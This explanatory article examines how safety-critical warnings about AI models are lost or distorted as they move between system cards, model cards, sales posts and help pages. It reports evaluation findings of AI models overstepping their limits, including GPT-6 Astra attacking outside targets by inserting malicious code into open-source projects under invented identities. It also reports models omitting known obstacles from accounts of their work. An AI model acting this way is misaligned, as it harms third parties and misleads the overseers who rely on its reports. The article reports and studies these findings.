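# How safety-critical information gets lost when AI documentation serves many audiences

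## What AI documentation contains and who reads it

AI documentation records what data went into an AI system, how its developer tested it, what it does well and where it fails. Ten years ago, a company that released a machine-learning model might attach a research paper, a software manual or nothing. A large release from a leading laboratory now comes with a long safety report, a launch announcement, pages for programmers, rules for customers and a help centre, and different staff write each for different readers.

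The documents matter for safety because the people who discover a model's failures can rarely prevent the harm themselves. For example, a tester might learn that a model invents drug dosages under certain conditions, but the nurse who needs to know this works for another organisation, and the information must pass through several documents to get there.

### The documents

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each trained model come with a one- or two-page document stating its intended uses, test results and limitations. They were particularly concerned that average scores can hide failures. A face-analysis model can be accurate overall and still fail far more often on darker-skinned women, so they asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people and conditions of use. The readership has since grown. In its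 2022 *Model Card Guidebook*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts publicly shared models, lists developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and the people whom models affect. The company hopes that one card can be a "boundary object" for them all, something that several groups use together but understand differently, though it acknowledges that this is difficult.

A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet of operating limits with each component. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation schemes and found that those for data usually cover what each record represents, how the collectors obtained and cleaned the data, and which uses to avoid. Details that seem trivial can matter. For example, the recording equipment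 used for a voice dataset can limit where a model trained on that dataset will work.

System cards are the longer safety and capability reports that leading developers publish with major models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point safety overview. It then covers tests of harmful requests, "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model out of its safety training), health advice, factual errors and deception, and includes findings from outside testers. OpenAI also revises the card, and its change log has six entries from the first four weeks, one of which corrects health scores from a misconfigured test.

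Sales material covers much of the same ground in a different tone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the same model, combines score tables with testimonials from customers such as the trading firm Jane Street, and puts many of the qualifications in footnotes. It also includes operating details that programmers are unlikely to look for in an announcement. When a safety check interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but in software that calls the model directly, the task stops. Developers building services that run unattended need to know this more than they need any benchmark score.

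Documents about the same product can also open with very different information. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the opening highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include the finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with the line "A new standard for professional work" and puts safety and alignment sixth among its seven headings. A manager about to delegate professional work to either model has good reason to want the finding about omitted obstacles early.

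Three more kinds of document complete the set. Developer documentation tells programmers how to connect a product to the model. Usage policies set out what customers may not do with it. Help pages answer the questions of ordinary users. Companies divide the writing in different ways, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Document | Usual writer | Main readers | Decision the reader makes |
|---|---|---|---|
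| Datasheet | The team that collected the data | Engineers training a model | Whether the data suits the task |
| Model card | The team that trained the model | Downstream developers, who build on someone else's model | Whether to build on it, and what to test again |
| System card | Research and safety staff | Outside researchers, regulators, risk staff at large customers | Whether the safeguards match the dangers |
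| Developer documentation | Technical writers and product engineers | Programmers | Which settings and checks to build in |
| Usage policy | Legal and policy staff | Customers and their lawyers | Whether a planned use is allowed |
| Sales material | Marketing and sales staff | Buyers, investors, the press | Whether to buy |
| Help pages | Support staff | Everyday users | Whether to rely on an answer or check it |

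Winecoff and Bogen think one very thorough document could not replace the seven. Technical reports on models such as GPT-4 can exceed fifty pages of dense language, which serves AI researchers but confuses most other readers.

### From the test bench to the customer

The main path for information runs from research to product, then to sales, and then to the customer. Researchers find a failure and measure it. Product managers and designers decide what the product will do about it and what its instructions will contain. Sales staff describe the product to a buyer. The buyer is often a deployer, meaning an organisation, such as a hospital or a police force, that uses the system in its own work. The deployer then trains its staff. Each point where information passes from one team or organisation to another is a handover.

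Nearly everyone on this path both reads and writes documentation. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of a compliance team that studies the engineers' documents to judge a system, then writes its own document for engineers listing prohibited uses. Most of the people in the middle therefore write summaries based on other people's summaries.

Regulators and investors receive documents about the model without operating it, but both can put pressure on the company that does. Their needs also shape what gets written. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation to help policymakers evaluate how a company manages risk. Winecoff and Bogen expect this documentation to lack the practical detail that a deployer wants. Investors have reason to watch test scores because high scores help win customers.

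One number from the GPT-6 Astra launch shows how a measure passes from research teams to the press. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, describes how separate research teams at OpenAI calculate their own measures and send them to a central team, which publishes them. The launch post's table has a row called "Internal hallucination benchmark", with a score of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor. "Hallucination" usually means that a model presents something false as fact, but this benchmark probably measures only how often a model misdescribes its own capabilities. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the post that Astra is three times less likely than its predecessor to do that, which is close to the ratio of the two scores (2.9). The business press later reported the figure as Astra's "hallucination rate", without mentioning capabilities.

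OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, and warned in the system card against reading those results as error rates in everyday use. That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, put Astra's hallucination rate at 51%. A buyer could see hallucination rates of 4.2% and 51% for the same model in the same week, and both could be correct.

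### The four parts of a warning

A safety-critical limitation is a known way in which a model fails that could cause serious harm if the people using it do not know about it. This definition excludes harmless failures, such as a chatbot writing dull poetry. It also excludes undiscovered failures, which may be deadly but which documentation cannot warn about.

A complete warning of this kind has four parts: the condition under which the failure occurs, the failure itself, its size (how often and how bad), and the action the reader should take. Separating these parts makes it easier to follow such a warning from reader to reader. This breakdown is specific to this reference and is not an industry standard.

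OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card includes an example from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The condition was that Astra faced difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed, the internet seemed reachable, and the instructions didn't say whether using it was allowed. The failure was that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software under invented identities. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the testers changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

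Given the last figure, anyone who sets Astra a task like this should write the boundary into the instructions and still expect an occasional breach. But the card presents the finding as evidence about the model's behaviour, so readers have to work out the advice themselves. Any report of the finding's size should also mention that Astra often considered whether its surroundings might be simulated, and that the institute could not tell how far this influenced its actions.

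Leaving out any one part makes the rest misleading in a different way. Without the condition, the finding becomes "Astra attacks open-source projects", which would alarm a company that uses Astra to draft letters. Without the size, a security manager cannot rank the finding against other risks. Without the action, the reader is worried but doesn't know what to do about it.

### A worked example: 59% of what?

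The condition is perhaps the easiest part to lose, because it is often in a subordinate clause. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, is a good example because the arithmetic is simple. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health and business (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. A model may answer a question or decline it.

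According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. So of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly and the rest partially or not at all.

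How many wrong answers is that? It depends on accuracy. Artificial Analysis ranks the model second for accuracy without stating a percentage in the announcement, so take 60% as an assumed figure. Out of 100 questions the model then gets 60 right and 40 remain. Of those 40, 59% are wrong, which makes 23.6. The other 16.4 are questions that it declined or answered only in part. In general:

share of all answers that are wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

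Without the phrase "it could not answer correctly", the sentence becomes "GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrong on 59% of the questions", which is false. Under the assumption, it is also impossible, because 59 wrong answers and 60 right ones add up to more than 100 questions. The short version overstates the share of wrong answers by a factor of two and a half, and this factor grows with accuracy, reaching five for a model that is 80% accurate. The mistake can do harm even though it errs toward caution. A buyer who believes it may pick a worse model, and a user who expects six errors in ten and meets far fewer may take the next warning less seriously.

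The bare rate also fails as a way to compare models. Artificial Analysis credits Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the developer Anthropic, with an accuracy of 68% and a "net score" of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the missing numbers follow:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
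|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60% (assumed) | 59% | 23.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% (derived) | about 22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% (derived) | 11% | about 5 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is about nine points less accurate than Fable 5.1, but it gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers because it usually declines to answer when it does not know. A law firm that cannot check every citation should probably prefer it, though a novelist looking for ideas might not. In the first two rows, Fable 5.1 has the higher hallucination rate but gives slightly fewer wrong answers on the assumed accuracy, which readers could not work out from the rates alone.

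Even the 23.6% figure is for hard questions at one setting, so it is not a reliable estimate for a customer-service chat. It is also reported without advice on what to do about it. A programmer might make the product look up facts in a trusted source, while an office manager might have someone check each answer.

### Simplifying and withholding

A page that simplifies honestly can look identical to one that withholds information. In honest simplification, the writer omits detail to suit the reader, believes that what remains is true, and leaves the full version where the reader can find it. In withholding, the writer knows that the detail would change the reader's decision and omits it for that reason.

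The opening of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised scope, and gives Astra's rate as 0%. In the system card, OpenAI adds that a zero on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, and also reports the British result of 60 in 499. A buyer who reads only the post gets a more favourable impression of Astra than the evidence supports. The case is borderline because OpenAI published the rest and linked to it, so it did not withhold the information.

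The 4.2% benchmark is harder to classify. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that the system card does not even give the number of test items. The figure dropped to 2% on launch day and was back at 4.2% by the following evening, and Forlini had to reconstruct the changes from archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check this.

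Some selection is unavoidable. When OpenAI opened a public website for its safety results in 2025, it described them as "a subset" of its evaluations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Winecoff and Bogen separate documentation from transparency because a company can keep complete internal records and publish little of them. A better format may bring back a warning that a writer cut for brevity, but if someone decided to keep the warning inside the company, only a person with the authority to demand the internal record, such as a regulator, an auditor or a court, can recover it.

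## How one document can mean different things to different groups

A warning can get lost even when nobody withholds it, because two groups can read the same page and take different things from it. Sociologists call such a page a boundary object, a term Hugging Face borrowed for model cards. Star and Griesemer (1989) set out the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* after studying a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Their account explains how people can share a document for years without agreeing about what it means, which is a problem when the document contains a safety warning.

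### The Berkeley museum

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in 1908. She wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns replaced them. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation, while the trappers who sold them animals mostly wanted money. University administrators judged the museum by the funding and prestige it brought.

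Trappers and zoologists wanted a dead bobcat for different purposes. In a 1911 letter, Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head. A broken skull made little difference to someone selling skins, but it made the specimen less useful to a zoologist.

The museum succeeded anyway, and Star and Griesemer conclude that people can cooperate without consensus. Grinnell taught collectors exactly how to preserve and label an animal, and left them free to ignore the theory. The groups also shared specimens, field notes and maps, which each could use in its own way. These were boundary objects, "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but stable enough for everyone to recognise them as the same thing. Groups define such objects loosely for common use and fill in the detail for their own work.

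Star and Griesemer describe four types and say there may be others. The museum examples below are theirs, and the AI examples are rough equivalents.

| Type | What it is | At the museum | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed store from which each group takes what it needs | The specimen collection | A database of test results |
| Ideal type | A simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The concept of a species | The "typical user" in a product plan |
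| Coincident boundaries | One outline that groups fill with different contents | California, which collectors mapped by trails and campsites and biologists by ecological zones | A model's name, which means failure rates to a tester and features to a sales team |
| Standardised form | The same questions for everyone | The record a collector filled in for each animal | A model card template |

A repository can hold a complete warning, but readers have to know to look for it. An ideal type omits local detail by design, so a failure that affects only a few unusual users tends to be left out. With coincident boundaries, two teams can discuss the same model without noticing that one of them has never seen the failure rates.

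### What a standard form leaves out

Standardised forms matter most here because model cards are an example of them. Star and Griesemer write that the advantage of such forms is that they leave out "local uncertainties", for instance about how someone collected an animal.

This made sense for Grinnell. The museum's zoologists compared many records of where each species lived with maps of temperature, rainfall and other factors to find matching patterns. One doubtful record among hundreds did little harm, but the records would have been very hard to compare if collectors had each described their doubts in their own words.

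The most important part of a warning may be the uncertainty about a particular group. Suppose an evaluator asks a medical chatbot 200 questions about drug doses and gets three wrong answers, all among the nine questions about children under two. If the form has a single box for the error rate, the evaluator writes 1.5%. But the rate for children under two was three in nine, or 33%, and with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. A pharmacist at a children's hospital needs to know both that the rate may be very high and that nobody has measured it well. The form has no room for either, or for the age group affected, so the pharmacist sees only a 1.5% error rate that is wrong for the patients at risk.

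Forms can also protect a warning. Grinnell's collectors had to record the habitat and time of capture, which many would probably have left out otherwise. A model card template with a compulsory box for "conditions under which this fails" would do the same for the chatbot. Grinnell never relied on short records alone. The museum's instructions, which Star and Griesemer quote, told collectors to note even details that seemed almost worthless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need. An AI developer can follow this rule by keeping the evaluator's notes and linking to them from the card.

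### Star's correction

As the idea of boundary objects spread, people simplified it. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object!"), complained that much of the later work had concentrated on interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups can read the same thing differently. The original account had two other components.

Another component is what information the groups need and how they work. Grinnell needed to know where each animal came from to map a species, and collectors had to supply this if they wanted the museum's money or scientific recognition. Both sides therefore had a reason to get the label right. If nobody's work depends on a document, its flexibility mostly makes it easier to misunderstand.

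The remaining component is movement between the loose version everyone shares and the detailed versions groups make for themselves. For example, a hospital might turn a supplier's general model card into instructions for one ward. Someone then has to check the ward's instructions whenever the supplier updates the card, and tell the supplier when nurses discover a new failure. Without these checks and reports, the two versions become inconsistent. In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes on a blog, Star adds that administrators and regulators often try to control the movement and make the loose and detailed versions equivalent. A compulsory model card could have this effect if the hospital gave nurses the card instead of the ward's instructions.

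Moving between groups doesn't by itself make a document a boundary object. *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts* (Lee, 2007) questioned the assumption that it does, drawing on a year-long ethnographic study of people working together. Calling a model card a boundary object is a claim about what people do with it, so it needs evidence.

### Where clearer writing helps

The management scholar Paul Carlile studied why information crosses some boundaries inside companies but not others. For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), Carlile observed four departments that depended on one another to make a high-volume product. People were invested in what they already knew, so accepting another department's knowledge could leave them worse off. In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004), Carlile developed these findings into a framework of three boundaries, each harder to cross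 than the one before.

At a syntactic boundary, the groups lack a shared vocabulary. A researcher might write that "the classifier's recall drops on out-of-distribution scans", which most hospital managers would not understand. The researcher could instead write that the software misses more tumours on images unlike the ones it learned from, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner. Once the groups share a vocabulary, they can simply transfer what they know.

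At a semantic boundary, groups use the same words to mean different things. Machine-learning engineers often use a "validation set" to tune a model during development, so "validated on 10,000 scans" may mean only that they used those scans for tuning. A doctor could easily think it means the finished product had been tested on patients. This kind of misunderstanding is harder to catch than jargon because neither side has any reason to ask what the other means. The writer has to find out how readers understand the words, usually by showing them a draft.

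At a pragmatic boundary, the receiving group stands to lose something by acting on the warning. For example, a sales representative about to sign a contract with a hospital that uses an unfamiliar scanner may understand the warning about missed tumours, but passing it on might lose the sale, however clearly it is worded. According to Carlile (2004), in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, the groups have to negotiate trade-offs and develop common interests, and problems arise when a company treats such a boundary as a matter of sending information across.

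Carlile illustrates this with jet engines. In the early 1990s General Electric began to sell its engines at cost and earn its profit from servicing them. This only worked if the engines were easy to service, so the company brought maintenance staff together with design engineers and let them press for design changes. Its rival Pratt and Whitney also recognised that servicing mattered and bought service companies, but it didn't change how it designed engines or organised its staff, and it usually lost money servicing its own engines. This is one case, told with hindsight, and General Electric may have had other advantages, but it is a good example of a company that understood a message and could not act on it.

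The boundaries are nested, so groups with conflicting interests also need shared words and meanings. Clear writing is therefore always necessary, but it is enough only when vocabulary is the whole problem. An easy way to check whether the warning was understood is to ask the receiving team to restate it in its own words. If the team can't, the writer should rewrite the warning. If the team restates it correctly and still does nothing, it may have good reasons to think the risk is small. If it doesn't, someone has to change a budget, a deadline or a commission, or give a person the authority to stop the release. Even then, clear writing prevents anyone from later claiming to have misunderstood.

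### What AI researchers have observed

The most detailed AI example comes from a Google team that built an assistant for grading prostate cancer in biopsy images. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened when the team wrote training materials for the pathologists who would use the assistant.

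The team found that standard measures such as precision and recall did not help pathologists decide when to trust the assistant, partly because the pathologists didn't know how often they made the same mistakes themselves. The team therefore compared the model's errors with those of pathologists and wrote advice that started from the doctor's own judgement. For example, if a pathologist was unsure whether a cancer belonged in grade group 1 or 2, and the assistant suggested 1, that suggestion might deserve a careful look. Unlike an accuracy score alone, this advice includes a condition and an action. In a survey afterwards, pathologists singled it out as the most useful part of the materials.

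Different engineers also knew about different oddities in the model's behavior, and nobody had collected them until the team needed to explain them to users. For example, the model might mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do.

Pathologists met a pragmatic boundary when they asked how the model performed on difficult kinds of case, such as crushed tissue. The team could not tell them, because the experts who labelled its data had mainly recorded the cancer grade. More labels would take more of the experts' time, and the team paid for them only later, when the model had almost stopped improving and the engineers thought the labels might reveal its errors. Those labels also gave the pathologists their answer.

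Cai and colleagues observed these changes directly, so the case is good evidence that writing for users can alter a product. It is weaker evidence that the training materials made diagnosis safer. The 20 pathologists in the trial graded cancers more accurately with the assistant than without it, but all of them had received the materials, so the trial cannot separate the materials' effect from the assistant's.

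*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) reports similar findings from interviews with 21 practitioners at 14 other organisations about how designers and engineers work together. In ordinary software, engineers can hide the inner workings and give designers a simple description of what the program does. Successful AI teams instead shared rough, low-level details, which Subramonyam and colleagues call "leaky abstractions". A designer who knows only that a model "finds tasks in emails", for example, cannot plan for the emails it misreads.

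The format of such exchanges can be a problem. Google's training materials were a slide deck, and AI practitioners often use slides as boundary objects. But practitioners also find slides slow to make and inadequate as documentation, according to work by Piorkowski and colleagues cited in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023).

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna et al., 2022) proposes structured summaries of datasets. Pushkarna and colleagues observed that teams which wrote several cards developed a more precise vocabulary for uncertainty, so practice with a form can teach people to record doubts. Some colleagues who came across finished cards also wrote their own without being required to. But teams that left the card until the end felt that it added a lot of work, and quality depended on the writer's care and knowledge of the data. The claim that data cards "effectively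 act as boundary objects" is an inference from their design. Testing it would require checking what readers from different groups understood and did.

Public model cards are a harder case because the writer may never meet the reader. Hugging Face hopes they can serve everyone, but the evidence from the same period is discouraging. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) checked 132 documents, 102 of them model cards and the rest ordinary project descriptions, against 22 yes-or-no questions. Only 32% listed uses to avoid. The cards on Hugging Face contained about as much information as project descriptions that never mentioned model cards, and the cards for popular models were no fuller than those for less popular ones. Hugging Face applied the label "Model Card" to whatever description the uploader had written, without checking it. In Star's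 terms, the working arrangements were missing, because an uploader could leave out the limitations without interrupting anyone's work.

The count measured only whether each kind of information was present, and today's cards may be better. Some cards were good even then. Someone installing cameras could act on Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces, because it described the model's trouble with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes.

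Bhat and colleagues also built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in each section of a model card while they work, and tested it with 16 people. Three of the eight who used the tool wrote about ethical concerns, compared with none of the eight who worked without it. But the tool did not help people find the three inconsistencies planted in the card they started from. Its users fixed 9 of a possible 24, and the others fixed 10. Bhat and colleagues suggest that future work study model cards as boundary objects, an idea their own results do not test.

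### Whose interests a shared document serves

Some critics think the boundary object approach assumes too much harmony between groups. According to the doc.surf encyclopaedia entry *boundary object*, Isto Huvila used archaeological reports to argue that making a boundary object always expresses one group's dominance to some degree. Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard (2010) object that the literature treats boundary objects too mechanically and neglects politics between groups. They want researchers to ask why particular people chose a particular object.

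Star and Griesemer had conceded part of this in 1989. They admit to a "managerial bias" because the surviving records covered the director and the sponsor in far more detail than the trappers. They also mention coercion and silencing as other ways to settle how a group describes the world, and predict that a protocol that only imposes one group's view will fail. Carlile's pragmatic boundary addresses Kimble and colleagues' objection more directly because it is defined by conflicting interests.

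Huvila's criticism is harder to answer for AI. The developer usually chooses a model card's tests, headings and wording, and pays for any missing data. Even in Google's unusually cooperative project, the pathologists could ask for labels, but the team decided when to buy them. Such documents can still be useful, and the pathologists' questions improved both the materials and the model. But an empty box in a model card may reflect what the developer was willing to pay for, as well as what it knew.

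The prediction that imposed protocols fail also depends on whether the other groups can refuse to take part. A trapper who disliked Grinnell's rules could sell the skin to someone else. A patient whose biopsy goes through an AI system doesn't have that choice and probably never sees the card. A hospital can refuse to buy the system until the developer fills in the missing box, and a regulator may be able to require the developer to do so.

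## What happens to a warning each time it is restated

A warning can change at every handover between an evaluator and a hospital pharmacist, even if everyone involved is honest and understands it.

### Four ways to change a warning

Suppose an evaluator writes this warning after testing an assistant that reads prescriptions: "On handwritten prescriptions, the assistant misplaced the decimal point in 14 of 200 doses. Faint scans may be the cause. A pharmacist should check every handwritten dose." The warning includes the condition under which the assistant fails, the type of failure, its frequency, a possible cause and a recommended action.

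The simplest change is to leave something out. A product manager who is short of space writes, "The assistant misplaced the decimal point in 14 of 200 handwritten doses." This is true, but the pharmacist now has to work out what to do. The omission is hard to notice because the shorter version makes sense on its own.

Removing a hedge takes even less effort. "Faint scans may be the cause" becomes "Faint scans cause the error", and a hospital that believes this might buy better scanners and stop checking doses. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a test of AI rewriting. A radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. The AI paraphrase dropped "possible" and attributed the space to the disease, which could lead a doctor to treat the disease too early.

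If a restatement drops the condition that the prescriptions were handwritten, the finding becomes "The assistant misplaces the decimal point in 7% of doses." If one prescription in ten is handwritten and the assistant reads printed ones perfectly, the true overall rate is 0.7%, so the new sentence overstates the problem tenfold. A sales team could use the same numbers to advertise 99.3% accuracy, which would be true but would mislead any ward that still writes prescriptions by hand. If the denominator is dropped too, readers see only "14 errors" and can't tell whether the error rate is high or low. The 59% hallucination rate is also hard to interpret without its context.

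Researchers sometimes drop the conditions on a finding in their own abstract, before anyone else restates it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation research present a result about particular models as a result about AI in general. In its hypothetical example, a team tests the small model GPT-4o mini without web search or a reasoning mode, then writes in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

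The remaining change is to replace the evidence with a verdict, such as "The assistant passed prescription testing with minor issues." In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on only the conclusion. Companies have to do this because a board that oversees twenty products cannot read every test. But readers who never see the evidence have to trust whoever wrote the verdict, and March and Simon pointed out that this gives the writer a good deal of influence. In this case somebody decided that a tenfold dosing error was "minor", and later readers can't tell that the verdict involved a judgment about how serious the error was.

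### Why people pass on less than they know

Lack of space explains only some of these changes. People also dislike delivering bad news, even when it isn't their fault. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) gave participants a message telling a stranger to phone home about good or bad news. They were more willing to pass on the content when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. The participants had no responsibility for the news and would probably never meet the stranger again, whereas an employee who tells a manager about a dangerous fault in a product also risks blame and a delayed launch.

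Reassurance also seems to spread more easily than alarm. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* describes online groups in which one member knew whether a simulated disaster was coming, and members could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals. In groups of 20, "safe" signals reached about 40% of members within ten seconds even when the disaster was coming. Experience may help, since in a later experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds.

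Some people pass on few doubts because they have few. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how doubt about a technology varies with a person's distance from it. The engineers who produce knowledge about the technology have many doubts because they see the failed tests and awkward assumptions. Opponents and people committed to a rival technology also have many. People in between, who are committed to the technology but do not produce the knowledge about it, have the fewest. MacKenzie called this dip in doubt the certainty trough.

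Sales and product staff at an AI company could easily fit this description, because their work depends on the model and they mostly see it through finished reports and rehearsed demonstrations. A salesperson in the trough who leaves out a warning may sincerely think it unimportant, so training in honesty would not help much, though an afternoon spent watching the model fail might. This extrapolates from missiles, however, and MacKenzie sketched the curve from historical and interview evidence, without a measured scale.

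The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that the curve did not fit climate modellers well. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), based on fieldwork among atmospheric scientists in the United States, Lahsen argued that the people who build a model can also be too sure of it. The modellers had invested years in their models and had professional reasons not to air their doubts, while some scientists outside the modelling groups were better at seeing the faults. It was also unclear who counted as a producer, because a modeller who builds one component uses many that other people built. AI developers work in a similar way, so a company that asks only its own researchers about a model's weaknesses may miss some that outside testers or regular users could name.

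### Chains of people

Psychologists study restatement with a version of the game of telephone. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment in which people passed information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and chains that began with the same information ended up with different accounts. Participants' views of the agent's danger survived better than the facts did, because people adjusted the message to fit what they already believed. In computer simulations of this process, small biases grew more extreme along the chain, even when the original message contradicted them.

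Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, measured how much information was lost each time a message was passed on. They gave the first person in each of 14 chains balanced articles about either nuclear energy or food additives, and that person wrote a message for the next. At each step, a statement had a 35% to 37% chance of disappearing and a 43% to 46% chance of being distorted. New statements appeared about as often as old ones disappeared. In the nuclear chains, the share of negative statements grew as the message moved along.

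The volunteers had nothing to sell, and they passed on alarm more reliably than information, which complicates the idea that people keep quiet about danger. A warning about decimal points on handwritten prescriptions could therefore reach the public as "AI gets your medicine wrong" while the sales team tells hospitals about 99.3% accuracy, and a pharmacist couldn't learn from either version which doses to check.

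Handovers inside a company usually shorten a document. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated the effect of shortening from the effect of retelling. They used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. To form a chain, one online worker cut an abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that version to 500, and so on through 250 and 125 to 64. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the original. Each abstract had eight chains and eight direct summaries at every length, for a total of 1,280 summaries.

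The chains did worse, especially at preserving the most important information. Direct summaries were more likely to state the study's conclusion fully and correctly, by more than 15 percentage points according to the results section and about 25 according to the introduction. At 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% of the facts that survived intact in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries. Facts about who took part made up 29% in the chains and 14% in the direct summaries. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the relationship reversed after the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The last summary in one chain contradicted this finding.

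When the previous worker in a chain had written a very good summary, the next worker preserved most kinds of fact, though not the conclusion, about as well as someone working from the original, and sometimes better. A clear plain-language version can therefore help later readers, provided its writer gets the main point right.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They rated the strength of causal claims, scoring "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" lower than "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" highest. They counted a claim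 as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Bolder conclusion about humans from animal, cell or computer studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

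Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The study is observational, and some research may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate, so fixing the press releases might prevent less exaggeration than the table suggests. The finding is still a good reason to check the earliest summary most carefully, because later writers work from it.

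The universities also seem to have gained little from exaggerating. Exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely to get news coverage. Caveats were rare, but press releases that included one about a causal claim got coverage 69% of the time, against 51% for those without. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the fear that caveats put journalists off. Press officers may have responded to these findings. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the rate of overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the findings became widely known, though the samples were small and the drop may have other causes.

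### AI as a reteller

A manager who needs a half-page summary of a 200-page safety report can now ask a chatbot for one. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. One of those texts reported a trial in which weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the time limit, and added a general claim about safety.

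For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by three of the models with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for the AI summaries. Under their strict definition, changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counted as broadening a claim, though this often does no harm. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broad their conclusions were. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so a user who adds that instruction can't assume it has worked.

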